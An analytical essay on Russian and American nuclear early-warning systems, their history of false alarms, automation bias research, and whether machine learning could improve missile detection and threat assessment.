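Podvig had been watching for such corrections because a satellite that stops making them drifts away from its station. Drift was a reliable sign of failure for Oko satellites, whose sideways view required precise positioning. But four days later, Podvig wrote in Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Russian early-warning satellites may not be dead yet* (2026) that he might have "jumped the gun". Tundra satellites apparently look down at the Earth, so they can drift further and still work. Jonathan McDowell, who tracks satellites, had noted that the high points of four Tundra orbits had hardly moved. Another tracker, Scott Tilley, noticed that all four had begun shifting west together around September 2025, which looks more like a planned move than four breakdowns. He also picked up radio signals consistent with normal operation.

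Podvig found these arguments fairly convincing, though the orbits still looked unhealthy to him. He expected the situation to become clearer within months, but his archive lists no later post about the satellites. Russia may therefore have one to four working satellites, or conceivably none. The radio signals Tilley reported make four more likely than the December post suggested.

According to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Early warning* page, four Tundra satellites are believed to be enough to watch every potential launch area continuously, but reliable detection would probably take ten. In *EKS*, an article from about 2021, the researcher Bart Hendrickx thought that Tundra did not cover the Pacific, because a control station in Russia's Far East was not ready. *Early warning* now describes that station as receiving data, so Tundra may now cover the Pacific.

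Postol doubts that the new Tundra satellites can look down, because they use the same kind of elongated orbit as Oko. But the United States also has infrared sensors on similar orbits, so the orbit alone doesn't prove much. Hendrickx notes that Tundra's path lies further west than Oko's, which suggests that its designers expected it to view launches from North America against the Earth. But he also thinks that its camera probably uses vidicon tubes, a technology from the last century, and he could not tell how well it works against a sunlit background.

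### The radar network and the Ukrainian strikes

Russia's radars are in better shape. The *Early warning* page lists 15 working radars at 11 sites, ten in Russia and one in Belarus. Eleven of the radars are Voronezh models, which Russia builds from prefabricated sections. By about 2021, Hendrickx wrote, Russia's radars covered every direction from which an attack might come, which the Soviet Union had never achieved. Podvig was wrong about the radars in 2002, when he thought Russia was unlikely ever to rebuild its warning system. The system then depended on ageing radars, several of them in other former Soviet republics.

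Ukrainian drones attacked the site at Armavir, in southern Russia, on 23 May 2024. According to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Russian early-warning radar network in 2026* (19 August 2026), the attack appears to have damaged both Voronezh radars there, and it is not known whether they have resumed operation. The *Early warning* page still lists them as operational, so its total may be two too high. The radar at Orsk was also reportedly attacked on 26 May 2024, but it is unclear whether it was damaged. The August post mentions no later strikes on early-warning radars.

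A commentator on the Belarusian news site Charter97 said that Armavir watched the Mediterranean as far as Morocco, and that Russia could no longer detect American launches from that direction early. The exact area is uncertain, but a southern direction fits Armavir's location. Missiles from silos in Wyoming, Montana and North Dakota would come over the Arctic instead, so the damage at Armavir has little effect on Russia's warning of a attack from those silos. The state of Olenegorsk, in the far north-west, is a bigger concern for that warning. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces could not establish whether the old radar there still works or whether its replacement has started operating.

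Russia has a partial substitute in Don-2N, the large radar of Moscow's missile-defence system, which covers all directions. It filled some of the gap left when a radar in Latvia closed in 1998. However, it gives shorter warning because it is deep inside Russia, and it must also support missile defence at the same time.

### American sensors

The United States acquired the ability to launch on warning with its Defense Support Program satellites in the mid-1970s. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) describes the satellites as able to detect a missile launch anywhere on the Earth's surface. They reportedly detected every Scud that Iraq fired in the 1991 Gulf War, even though Scuds are much smaller than intercontinental missiles.

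Their successor is the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS). When Hendrickx compared it with Tundra, it had four satellites, each staying above a fixed point on the equator and carrying two sensors. One sensor scans a wide area for launches, while the other stays pointed at a smaller area to detect faint or short-burning missiles. Three more scanning sensors were on satellites in elongated orbits, and some of the older satellites were still working. The United States has since added two SBIRS satellites.

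The replacement programme, Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared, again centres on a few large satellites. A separate programme is putting many smaller ones into low orbits, from which they can track missiles after their engines stop. The number of satellites matters because they are targets. Stein (2026) writes in *Taking LEO Off the Board* that the Soviet Union developed anti-satellite weapons to threaten the relatively few American early-warning satellites, and that Russia still regards destroying American satellites as part of the opening of a nuclear war. Losing early-warning satellites would also harm the United States more than Russia, because it relies more heavily on warning from space.

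### What software already does

Missile flight times are so short that designers had little choice but to rely on automation. Podvig wrote in 2002 that the procedures for assessing warning data and deciding what to do have to be "almost automatic", and that they must be extraordinarily reliable because there may be no time to correct a mistake.

Oko satellites sent their telescope images to a ground station at Serpukhov-15, south-west of Moscow, for processing. Operators probably also had a wide-angle view from smaller telescopes as a separate check. Tundra satellites should be able to do much of the processing on board. An anonymous source in Russia's defence industry told the news agency TASS that they can also track a missile's trajectory and predict its impact zone automatically. The data then go to a command centre at Solnechnogorsk. If they cross a fixed threshold, a warning can probably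 reach the top of the command system before officers confirm it.

Processing images on the satellite saves time, but if the satellite sends down mainly the results, operators have fewer images to check them against. American procedure has included checking the raw satellite data, which once exposed a false alarm that had started elsewhere in the system.

The Don-2N radar tracks incoming warheads for 68 short-range interceptors at five sites around Moscow. Such interceptors have seconds to act, so computers must do the tracking and guidance. It is unclear whether an officer has to approve each interception or only switches the system on and monitors it. *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces* reports a software upgrade of the radar and its command centre. The radar is also part of the early-warning network, so a fault in the new software could in principle affect the warning of an attack as well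 as Moscow's defence.

### What machine learning could add

The obvious use of AI here is to pick missile plumes out of the background. A scanner that Russian engineers described in 2016, probably for a future warning satellite, would sweep the whole visible face of the Earth every 4.2 seconds, or more than 20,000 times a day. If each sweep produced a million picture elements, a program would have to judge over 20 billion of them daily, and an error rate of one in a billion would still produce about 20 false detections. Requiring a bright spot to persist over several sweeps removes most random errors, but not a reflection that lasts for minutes. A trained program could also use how the spot brightens, moves and changes between wavelengths, and might find combinations of these signs that no engineer would think to specify.

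Better sensors could do some of what AI software would do. Hendrickx describes Russian research on detectors for a band of ultraviolet light that the ozone layer absorbs almost completely. Since hardly any of that light reaches space from the ground, a missile above the ozone layer would stand out without clever software. Having several satellites watch the same area also reduces false alarms, and an inspector can understand why.

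The case for machine learning is stronger for manoeuvring weapons. A glide vehicle such as Russia's Avangard steers in the atmosphere, so software has to consider a range of possible paths and narrow them down as new measurements arrive, rather than extend a single curve to the ground. A program trained on simulated flights could learn which turns are likely at a given speed and height, although an opponent might choose an unlikely one.

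The third use is combining data from different sensors and estimating what happens in the gaps between them. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, expect American warning systems to use AI in this way to reduce false alarms, confirm threats faster and tell warheads from decoys. They infer this from official documents and statements, including testimony by the head of US Strategic Command that AI would be central to modernising NC3, and do not report a working system. They also describe more ambition than Scharre and Depp saw at the Pentagon in June 2026.

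If Armavir is out of action, a program can estimate the path of a missile that another radar has already picked up, but it can't detect a missile that no sensor has observed. Satellites and radars are useful together because they rely on different physics, so they are unlikely to fail in the same way at the same time. But if one program merges their raw data into a single judgement, a fault in that program can look like agreement between two independent sources. A safer design would produce a separate assessment from each sensor network before combining them.

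### Why it is hard to test

A detection program has no real attack to learn from, so it depends largely on recordings of test firings and space launches. Russia's deputy defence minister said in December 2019 that the Tundra satellites had detected 64 ballistic missile launches, 35 of them foreign, and 136 space launches. These 200 launches are a tiny dataset by machine-learning standards, and most were of space rockets rather than missiles.

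Suppose a program had caught all 64 missiles. Its miss rate could still plausibly be as high as about 4.6 percent, because a program with that rate would have a 5 percent chance of catching all 64 ((1 − 0.046)⁶⁴ ≈ 0.05). If misses were independent, missing one in twenty would hardly affect the warning of an attack by hundreds of missiles. But misses might not be independent, because cloud, jamming or an unfamiliar kind of plume could hide a whole salvo.

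False alarms are more worrying, and operators would need about 300 years without one to show with 95 percent confidence that a system produces fewer than one a century. They can replay old recordings through new software, but Tundra recordings go back only to 2015. Eleven years of recordings without a false alarm would show, with the same confidence, only that the rate is below about one every four years. The recordings also would not include the fires, explosions and damaged sensors of a large war.

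Soviet engineers faced a version of this problem. Until 1981 they kept the Oko satellites about 30 degrees west of their eventual operating position, where they could not observe the American missile fields. Podvig thinks the satellites were probably watching test launches from California, though in 1994 he thought their main purpose there was to observe Soviet space launches. Either way, the engineers had to point the system at real launches. They then moved the satellites and put the system on combat duty in 1982. In 1983 the software mishandled reflected sunlight and nearly caused a serious false alarm. Years of watching real launches had not prevented this fault, though it has not been shown that the move caused it.

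Simulations can supply any number of imaginary attacks, but they contain only what their designers thought to include. The opponent also has some control over the data. More than half of the missile launches in Tundra's 2019 tally were foreign, and a country that knows others are recording its tests can make them unrepresentative. In a war it could attack when the sun is in a bad position for the satellites, fire on a lower, faster path than usual, or damage the sensors first. A program may give a confident answer in conditions that were absent from its training data, and nobody would have measured how often such answers are right.

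A new program could also raise operators' trust in the warning system more than it improves the system. Podvig made this argument in 2006 against Western offers to help repair Russia's network. He reasoned that operators who had watched the system decline would be wary of its alarms, whereas a one-off upgrade would raise their confidence before they had any experience with the new equipment. The argument is stronger for software that engineers retrain regularly, because each new version can fail in ways the previous one did not.

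## Deciding whether a warning is real

After a satellite or radar reports missiles, officers have a few minutes to assess whether the attack is real. They check one kind of sensor against another, consider whether the reported attack makes sense, and tell the next level of command how sure they are.

In 1980, the year of the best-documented false alarms, four US command centres shared the job of assessing missile warnings. NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that runs missile warning from Colorado, received data from every satellite and radar. The other three were the Pentagon's command centre, its alternate in Maryland, and the Nebraska headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. They received NORAD's analysis, plus direct data from the sensors that detect submarine-launched missiles.

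*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) uses declassified documents to reconstruct how the centres conferred. A missile display conference connected the duty officers, who held 1,500 to 2,000 of these a year, fewer than 100 of them about anything that might threaten North America. A threat assessment conference brought in commanders up to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and flying command posts could take off as a precaution. A missile attack conference would have added the president. Nobody had called one by 1980, and probably nobody has since.

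Soviet alarms passed through more levels. Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025) describes the satellite centre reporting to the early-warning army, the army to the Air Defence Forces, and the Air Defence Forces to the General Staff. The system labelled each alarm by size, for example "a single target" or "a massive launch". When an alarm went all the way up automatically, it arrived before the officers' assessment.

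### What an alarm is worth

A warning system can be very accurate and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm, because real attacks are so rare. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alarm means an attack:

P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) / [P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) + P(alarm | no attack) × P(no attack)]

Suppose the system has a 0.99 chance of raising an alarm if there is an attack, and a 0.001 chance of raising a false one on any given day. These numbers are only illustrative. On a calm day, when the chance of an attack might be one in a million, the rule gives

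0.99 × 0.000001 / (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.001

so an alarm means about a 0.1 percent chance of attack. In a million such days there would be about a thousand false alarms and one real attack. In a severe crisis, when the chance of an attack that day might be 1 percent, the same alarm means about 91 percent.

A second sensor can change these figures greatly or not at all. The table assumes that both sensors have the same error rates.

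| Evidence | Calm day | Severe crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 0.1% | 91% |
| A second alarm, from an independent sensor | 50% | 99.99% |
| A second alarm, from a sensor that repeats one in ten of the first one's false alarms | 1% | 99% |
| A second alarm, from a sensor with the same fault as the first | 0.1% | 91% |
| One alarm, while an independent sensor detects nothing | 0.001% | 9% |

The calm-day figure falls from 50 percent to 1 percent if the sensors share a tenth of their false alarms. Independence between the sensors is therefore more valuable than a modest gain in either one's accuracy. The bottom row matters just as much in practice, because false alarms usually come to light when one sensor detects nothing. The lack of a detection counts as evidence only if the sensor should have detected an attack by then, and radars detect missiles later than satellites do.

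The plausibility of the attack is evidence, just as a sensor reading is. If a real attack had a 1 percent chance of starting with a handful of missiles, and half of all false alarms showed a handful, then seeing five missiles would cut the odds of an attack by a factor of about fifty. In the crisis example, that alone would lower the probability of an attack from 91 percent to about 17 percent.

The false-alarm rate of 0.001 a day, or one in just under three years, may be too low. Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the 1980 alarms for the Armed Services Committee and published their findings in *Report on Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. According to Podvig, NORAD told them that its computers or communication equipment sent out false information two or three times a year. At that rate, about 0.007 a day, the chance that an alarm in the crisis example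 is real would be 59 percent instead of 91. Most such errors were probably too brief or too odd to count as alarms, so the true rate could be anywhere between the two.

A duty officer may know the sensors well but the political situation badly, while the reverse may be true of a president's advisers. The advisers need to know how often the system produces similar readings when there is no attack, and they can't learn that from a plain "yes" when they ask the officer whether a warning is real.

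### The record of false alarms

Almost no documents exist on the Soviet side, so Podvig relies on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. He is fairly confident that the most serious incidents are known. The American record is much fuller, which makes the American system look more accident-prone than it may have been.

| Alarm | What failed | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| January 1978, Soviet | Training data in a live computer | A check by the early-warning army's command centre |
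| March 1979, Soviet | The system processed a calibration track of an American missile as real | Unknown |
| November 1979, American | Test data on live displays | Satellites detected no launches |
| 28 May 1980, American | A computer chip | It lasted only seconds |
| 3 June 1980, American | The same chip | Satellites and radars detected nothing |
| 6 June 1980, American | The same chip | Satellites and radars, and memory of 3 June |
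| September 1983, Soviet | Software that misread sunlight | A visual check and an officer's judgement |
| January 1995, Russian | A launch notice that did not reach the radar crew | Unclear |

The Soviet alarm of 13 January 1978 began as a demonstration during a senior party official's visit to a radar site in the Far East. The commander ran the combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm went to every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. The early-warning army's command centre called it off about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land.

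NORAD had a similar accident on 9 November 1979. While its staff were testing software that simulated a Soviet attack, the simulation somehow appeared on the regular warning displays. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion. After a four-month investigation (NORAD, 1980), NORAD's commander admitted that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure.

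This alarm was dangerous because the software's designers had made it look real. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, it had the features of an all-out attack and appeared at all four command centres, so it did not look like a local glitch. But all four centres were displaying data from NORAD's computers, so their agreement was no evidence that the attack was real, as in the table's row for a shared fault. Bomber crews boarded their aircraft, ten fighters took off, and the president's flying command post took off without the president on board. After six minutes, the Union of Concerned Scientists writes, satellite data had failed to confirm any missiles, and leaders decided against retaliation.

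A faulty 46-cent chip caused the false alarms of 1980. NORAD's computers constantly sent the other centres a message giving the number of missiles detected, normally 000, partly to show that the line was working. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. On 28 May, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and nobody acted on it.

On 3 June the error lasted half an hour. Podvig's timeline, in Washington time, runs as follows:

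- *2:25 a.m.* SAC's display shows two submarine missiles, and 18 seconds later 200.
- *2:27* SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines.
- *2:28* NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything. SAC's display clears, and the crews shut down their engines but stay on board.
- *2:31* SAC's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles.
- *2:37* The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine missiles. It later shows 220 land-based missiles that have already landed.
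- *2:39* The Pentagon's duty officer calls a missile display conference. A minute later NORAD assesses the information as false.
- *2:49* The duty officer raises the call to a threat assessment conference, although by then, according to the senators, every command post was convinced that the data were wrong.
- *2:51* The flying command post of the Pacific Command takes off.
- *2:54* NORAD gives a formal "NO", and the conference ends three minutes later.

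This alarm was easier to dismiss than the one in 1979 because the numbers contradicted each other and kept changing, and if 220 warheads had landed, the officers would have had other ways of knowing. Ending the conferences still took 32 minutes. In one account, William Odom, a military aide, woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to report 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski intended to call President Carter, he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected no launches. The National Security Archive dated the episode to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980, which fits the hour and the numbers better.

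NORAD then returned its computers to the same configuration to reproduce the fault, which recurred on 6 June. SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again. The Secretary of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo to Carter, explains that a software fix installed after 3 June did not immediately recognise the repeat. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that this time officers did not escalate the matter to a threat assessment conference. Congress's audit office, GAO, concluded in 1981 that changes to the message format and better error checking should prevent another such alarm.

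### Petrov and the Norwegian rocket

On the night of 26 September 1983, a computer at the Soviet satellite centre reported that the United States had launched several missiles. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false, and the popular story is that he prevented a nuclear war.

Petrov's reasons for doubting the alarm are a good example of assessment. The crew's tests found nothing wrong with the equipment or software, but the picture from the satellites did not show a launch. Because the picture came from the same satellites as the alarm, it could expose a software error but perhaps not a fault in the sensors. Petrov's other reasons did not depend on the satellites. He thought that a surprise attack was unlikely, even in a tense year, and that the United States would not start a war with a handful of missiles. He also knew that the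 system was new and had raised false alarms before.

Podvig has no doubt that Petrov acted well, but he thinks people exaggerate the danger. The alarm had apparently already reached the General Staff, as other alarms did fairly regularly. Petrov's assessment then followed, passing through three more command centres, any of which could have recognised the alarm as false. There is no evidence that the General Staff was preparing to act. If it had acted, it could at most have obtained a preliminary command, because Soviet procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions before firing.

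The argument about waiting is the strongest of these, but it depends entirely on Soviet practice. The others rest partly on an absence of evidence in a very thin record. The event was serious enough for a high-level commission to investigate it for the defence minister. The argument about waiting also does not necessarily apply today. Since 2020 Russian doctrine has listed reliable data on a missile launch against Russia among the conditions for using nuclear weapons, so an alarm like Petrov's might matter more now. Podvig doubts that Russia's basic procedures have changed, but thinks a real move to launch on warning would definitely make false alarms more dangerous.

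The sensors worked correctly in January 1995, when the radar at Olenegorsk detected a Black Brant XII research rocket that Norway had launched towards the North Pole. Norway had given notice, but the notice probably never reached the radar's operators, and the rocket was much larger than any previously launched from the site. The most famous detail of the case is President Boris Yeltsin's claim, made the next day, that he had used his Cheget terminal during the incident. Podvig thinks he did not. No disinterested source with knowledge of the matter has confirmed the claim, and there is some evidence that officials demonstrated the terminal to Yeltsin the day after the launch, which may be where the claim came from.

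### When people act automatically

Harold Brown, the US defence secretary, assured Carter in 1980 that "human safeguards" left no chance of anyone taking an irreversible step after a false alarm. Podvig is much less confident. He argues that a person who follows a procedure without thinking adds no protection, because whoever wrote the procedure has already fixed the outcome. In *Is the Dead Hand back?* (Podvig, 2026) he applies this to the dispute about automatic retaliation. He thinks it matters little whether an officer turns a key because a red light is on or the light's signal turns the key directly. He thinks the dangerous automation is in the assessment of early-warning data and, in Russia, at the preliminary command.

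Podvig's best evidence is the American alarms of June 1980. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon saw no sign of an attack in the direct data from satellites and radars, but they still gave a lot of weight to a display of random numbers. Podvig can find no good reason for calling a threat assessment conference at 2:49. On 6 June, when everyone knew that the system was producing errors, SAC sounded its alarm anyway and kept its alert going for 13 minutes after the display conference had ended. No item on the checklist allowed an officer to dismiss the display as broken.

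But the same alarms show that the simplest form of the argument goes too far. NORAD told SAC's officers within minutes that no sensor had detected anything. An officer who calls NORAD purely from habit still adds protection, because the answer comes from data that the faulty chip has not affected. A person who only passes the alarm on, or confirms it on another screen with the same input, adds nothing. The routine's value therefore depends on whether it forces someone to consult an independent source.

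Petrov's case shows how judgement can add to a routine, because the technical checks had found no fault and an officer who relied on them alone would have reported a valid alarm. Another case also supports Podvig. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent an order to the whole command chain of the Strategic Missile Forces. About thirty command centres received it, and only one, at a missile division, obeyed. The 2026 article calls it an erroneous preliminary command, but Podvig's longer account explains that it was an order to raise the alert level, which is different from the step that opens the links for a launch order.

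More than 90% of those centres recognised the mistake, though no account explains how. That rate is impressive for a mistaken order to go on alert, but it would be far too low for a mistaken order to fire. Missile crews train to obey valid orders quickly, so the same people might be less sceptical of a more urgent order.

People also caused several of the alarms. A commander showing off a computer set off the Soviet alarm of 1978, and a failure to pass on a message probably led to the Norwegian one. GAO (1985) blamed the American false alarms on a bad chip and lax test procedures. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his criticism, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that officials prefer to blame a chip or a tape because it spares them from asking what is wrong with the organisation. He also points out that a Soviet missile test during one of these alarms, or a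 worse political climate, might have led officers to take further action.

Judgement also depends on assumptions. Hart and Goldwater noticed confusion among the officers after the alarm of 3 June, and worried that an enemy could exploit it by feeding stray data into the system. If officers learn to expect this, an obvious glitch will no longer reassure them, because it might be the start of an attack.

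None of the eight alarms ended in a launch, but eight cases are too few to show that people will catch the next one. If each alarm had carried a 20 percent chance of disaster, all eight would still have ended safely about one time in six. The real risk was surely lower, since some of these alarms lasted seconds or went no further than a phone call.

### Experiments on automation bias

Because nobody can rerun historical cases, researchers use experiments, with lower stakes, to measure how often people follow bad advice from a machine. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement.

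Both relying on automated systems and rejecting their output have contributed to fatal accidents. In 2003, errors in the Patriot air-defence missile system's automated tracking and identification, and crews leaving the system on its automated settings, contributed to two accidents that killed three people. In 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the crew had rejected their combat system's correct identification of the plane as civilian.

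*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on national security decisions. It surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail, practised five times, and then had ten attempts with seven or ten seconds each. After most answers, they received a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, described as either extensively tested or still being tested. The researchers randomised whether the suggestion was right and recorded whether participants changed their answers.

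Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate was 20 percent among people who knew least about AI, 25 percent among those who knew a little more, and 16 percent among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence among beginners that fades with experience. With AI advice, people who got every practice round right switched about 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got none right.

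These effects are statistically clear but small. The main models explain 2 percent or less of the variation in who switched. Switching is also a poor measure of bias by itself, because it is sensible for people who know they are guessing to listen to advice. About half the advice was correct, and the average participant got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing.

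The follow-up by Kahn and colleagues partly addresses this problem by counting answers that followed wrong advice. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. They analyzed only the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the answer.

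| | West Point cadets | General public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of rounds analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, when the advice was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, share of rounds analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

So the cadets were misled less than half as often. They also responded to advisers roughly as an officer should, switching nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, and about as often for an AI as for a human.

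The figures for rejecting correct advice look less reliable. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But they analysed 1,592 rounds for the public and 516 for the cadets, about as many as if they had counted every easier round with AI advice (702 × 5 × 0.45 ≈ 1,580 and 236 × 5 × 0.44 ≈ 519). If they did count every such round, people who were right from the start and kept their answer may appear in the table as rejecting good advice. The finding that cadets are misled less often would probably hold after a recount, since they were more often right at first and so had more chances to be talked out of a correct answer.

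It is uncertain whether military training explains the cadets' advantage, because they volunteered for the survey in return for a small course bonus, took it three years after the public did, and knew more about AI. The estimate in the third row adjusts for knowledge of AI and practice scores, but not for the years between the surveys.

Applying these findings to missile warning requires caution. The participants decided alone, with nothing at stake, about aircraft that were often hostile, whereas a warning officer works in a hierarchy, with checklists, and has never seen a true alarm. The experiments also measured only errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice. They could not measure errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine gives no alert. In missile warning, such an error could mean overlooking a real attack.

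In a 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people make more automation-bias errors with a machine that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. This finding applies more directly to a warning system that rarely makes mistakes. It fits the Soviet record, where operators knew their equipment was unreliable and treated its alarms accordingly, and it supports Podvig's 2006 warning about upgrades.

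### Could AI reduce false alarms?

A better program could, in principle, help a great deal. Suppose it cut the false-alarm rate in the earlier example from 0.001 a day to 0.0001 without missing more attacks. The chance of at least one false alarm over a 30-day crisis would fall from about 3 percent to 0.3 percent. Presidents would face fewer false emergencies, and bomber crews would start their engines less often, which matters because the other side may notice. In November 1979 the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that such errors were "fraught with a tremendous danger".

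Software could also help officers find reasons for doubt quickly. A program could check a radar track against published launch notices, flag that the sun is at a bad angle for the satellite, or find an old false alarm that looked similar. In 1983, software trained on many examples of reflected sunlight might have suppressed the alarm before Petrov had to judge it.

Most of the other false alarms could have been prevented without AI. Clearly marked test data and a separate computer for exercises would have prevented the Soviet alarm of 1978 and the American one of 1979. A simple rule comparing NORAD's messages with its sensor data would have caught the faulty chip, and a reliable way of passing on launch notices would have let the crew at Olenegorsk know what to expect. These fixes are cheaper than machine learning, and engineers can test them thoroughly.

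A lower false-alarm rate also makes each alarm more convincing. In the crisis example, the tenfold improvement would raise the chance that an alarm is real from 91 to 99 percent. If the improvement were real, leaders would be right to take an alarm more seriously. But they would have to take the new rate largely on trust, because false alarms that rare take a long time to measure. And if leaders became ten times as likely to act on a false alarm, the risk of their doing so would be no lower than before.

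Officers would also get less practice. In 1980, American duty officers held several display conferences a day, almost all about harmless events. If software filtered those events out, an officer might have to judge an alarm without ever having dismissed one. Exercises could make up for some of that, provided they included convincing false alarms as well as attacks.

Podvig imagines replacing the June 1980 display with a situation assessment from a sophisticated algorithm. The officers at SAC could dismiss the twos and zeros partly because NORAD knew where the numbers came from and could check the sensors behind them. If NORAD's staff did not understand how the algorithm had reached its assessment, a call to them might not establish whether the warning was real.

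## Judging whether the other side is preparing to attack

A missile alarm is more credible when an attack already seemed likely. Officials judge that likelihood from strategic warning, the evidence over days or weeks that an opponent is preparing for war, such as exercises, alerts, troop movements and speeches. According to Cortino and Murphy, the American inputs include commanders' assessments, secret intelligence, open sources and sensor data.

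Most of this evidence is ambiguous, because a state that fears an attack behaves much like a state that plans one. Both may send submarines to sea, disperse mobile missiles and move leaders closer to their bunkers. If each side mistakes the other's precautions for plans to attack, both can end up on high alert even though neither meant to attack.

### The Soviet RYAN model

The closest historical case of a computer model judging whether the other side is preparing to attack is RYAN, which belonged to the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service. The name comes from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack"; the model was also called VRYAN, which adds the word for "surprise". The fullest American account is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that the US government partly declassified in 2015. The Board read hundreds of documents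 and held more than 75 interviews with American and British officials.

The KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and began using it in 1979. It held 40,000 weighted pieces of data, reportedly chosen from the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had been decisive in the Second World War. About 200 employees entered new data, and the State Planning Committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force and currency reserves. The program fixed the total power of the United States at 100 and scored the Soviet Union on the same scale. Soviet experts believed that a score of 60 would keep the country safe from an American first strike, and that 70 would give a comfortable margin. If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. By 1984 the Soviet score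 was 45.

According to a partly censored passage in the review, the Soviet Union would attack first within a few weeks of the score falling below 40. This claim deserves little weight because the Board found no military plans tied to the model, and no evidence that the Politburo, the top Soviet leadership, had made contingency plans based on the monthly reports it received.

The KGB used the score, which measured strength, to judge US intentions. This required assuming that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority. A bad year for the Soviet economy could therefore raise the apparent danger of nuclear war even if US plans had not changed.

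Relative power is also a poor guide to whether a first strike would benefit the attacker, because that depends mostly on how many of the other side's warheads would survive. American simulations that approximated the model suggested that after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed for their wartime objectives. Those roughly 1,500 warheads would still have been enough to make an American attack suicidal.

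Nobody could check whether 40 was the right threshold, because the United States had never launched a first strike to compare it with. The Board suspected that Soviet leaders found the numbers appealing anyway, since almost all of them had trained as engineers.

### What agents had to report

In the spring of 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a conference of its officers that the new Reagan administration was preparing for war. He told agents abroad that their first priority was to give warning of a nuclear attack. A special KGB institute had until November to work out what the agents should look for, and some officers in the field thought the rush produced badly designed requirements.

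Agents had to find out which airfields served the president's flying command post and monitor the vice president's crisis staff. They also had to track the movement of gold, expensive jewellery and rare paintings. People who expect a war might move their valuables, but they also move them for many other reasons. A sign is evidence of a coming attack only if it is more common before an attack than at other times.

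In February 1983 KGB headquarters told its London office to report every two weeks, even if it had nothing new. Suppose an officer has a list of 20 signs, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of appearing in any two weeks for innocent reasons. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent, so the officer will usually have something to report. Reports that no signs had appeared would have helped show how often each sign appears in peacetime. But officers had little reason to send them, because headquarters already believed in the threat.

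None of the London officers who wrote political reports believed that an attack was imminent. Two complained that Moscow was wrong, and thought their own office was partly to blame because it had sent the alarmist reports Moscow wanted. Chatham House describes a cycle in which inflated reports led Moscow to want more of them. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and believe evidence that supports what one already thinks. An organisation can show it even when the people who collect its evidence are sceptical.

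American intelligence may have added to the KGB's fears of an attack with documents it had chosen for other purposes. The FBI noted that, in some double-agent operations, American agencies had supplied material that could be read as showing an intention to attack first.

### The dispute over Able Archer

Able Archer was a yearly exercise in which NATO headquarters practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. In 1983 it ran from 7 to 11 November. Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017) disputes the 2 November start date given in some accounts, citing a US Air Force report written at the time.

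The 1983 exercise differed from earlier ones. NATO tested new release procedures and simulated a move from normal readiness through several alert phases, whereas earlier exercises had started at general alert. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. Participants also made "slips of the tongue", calling B-52 bomber flights nuclear strikes. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents, these changes matched signs on the Soviet list for Britain.

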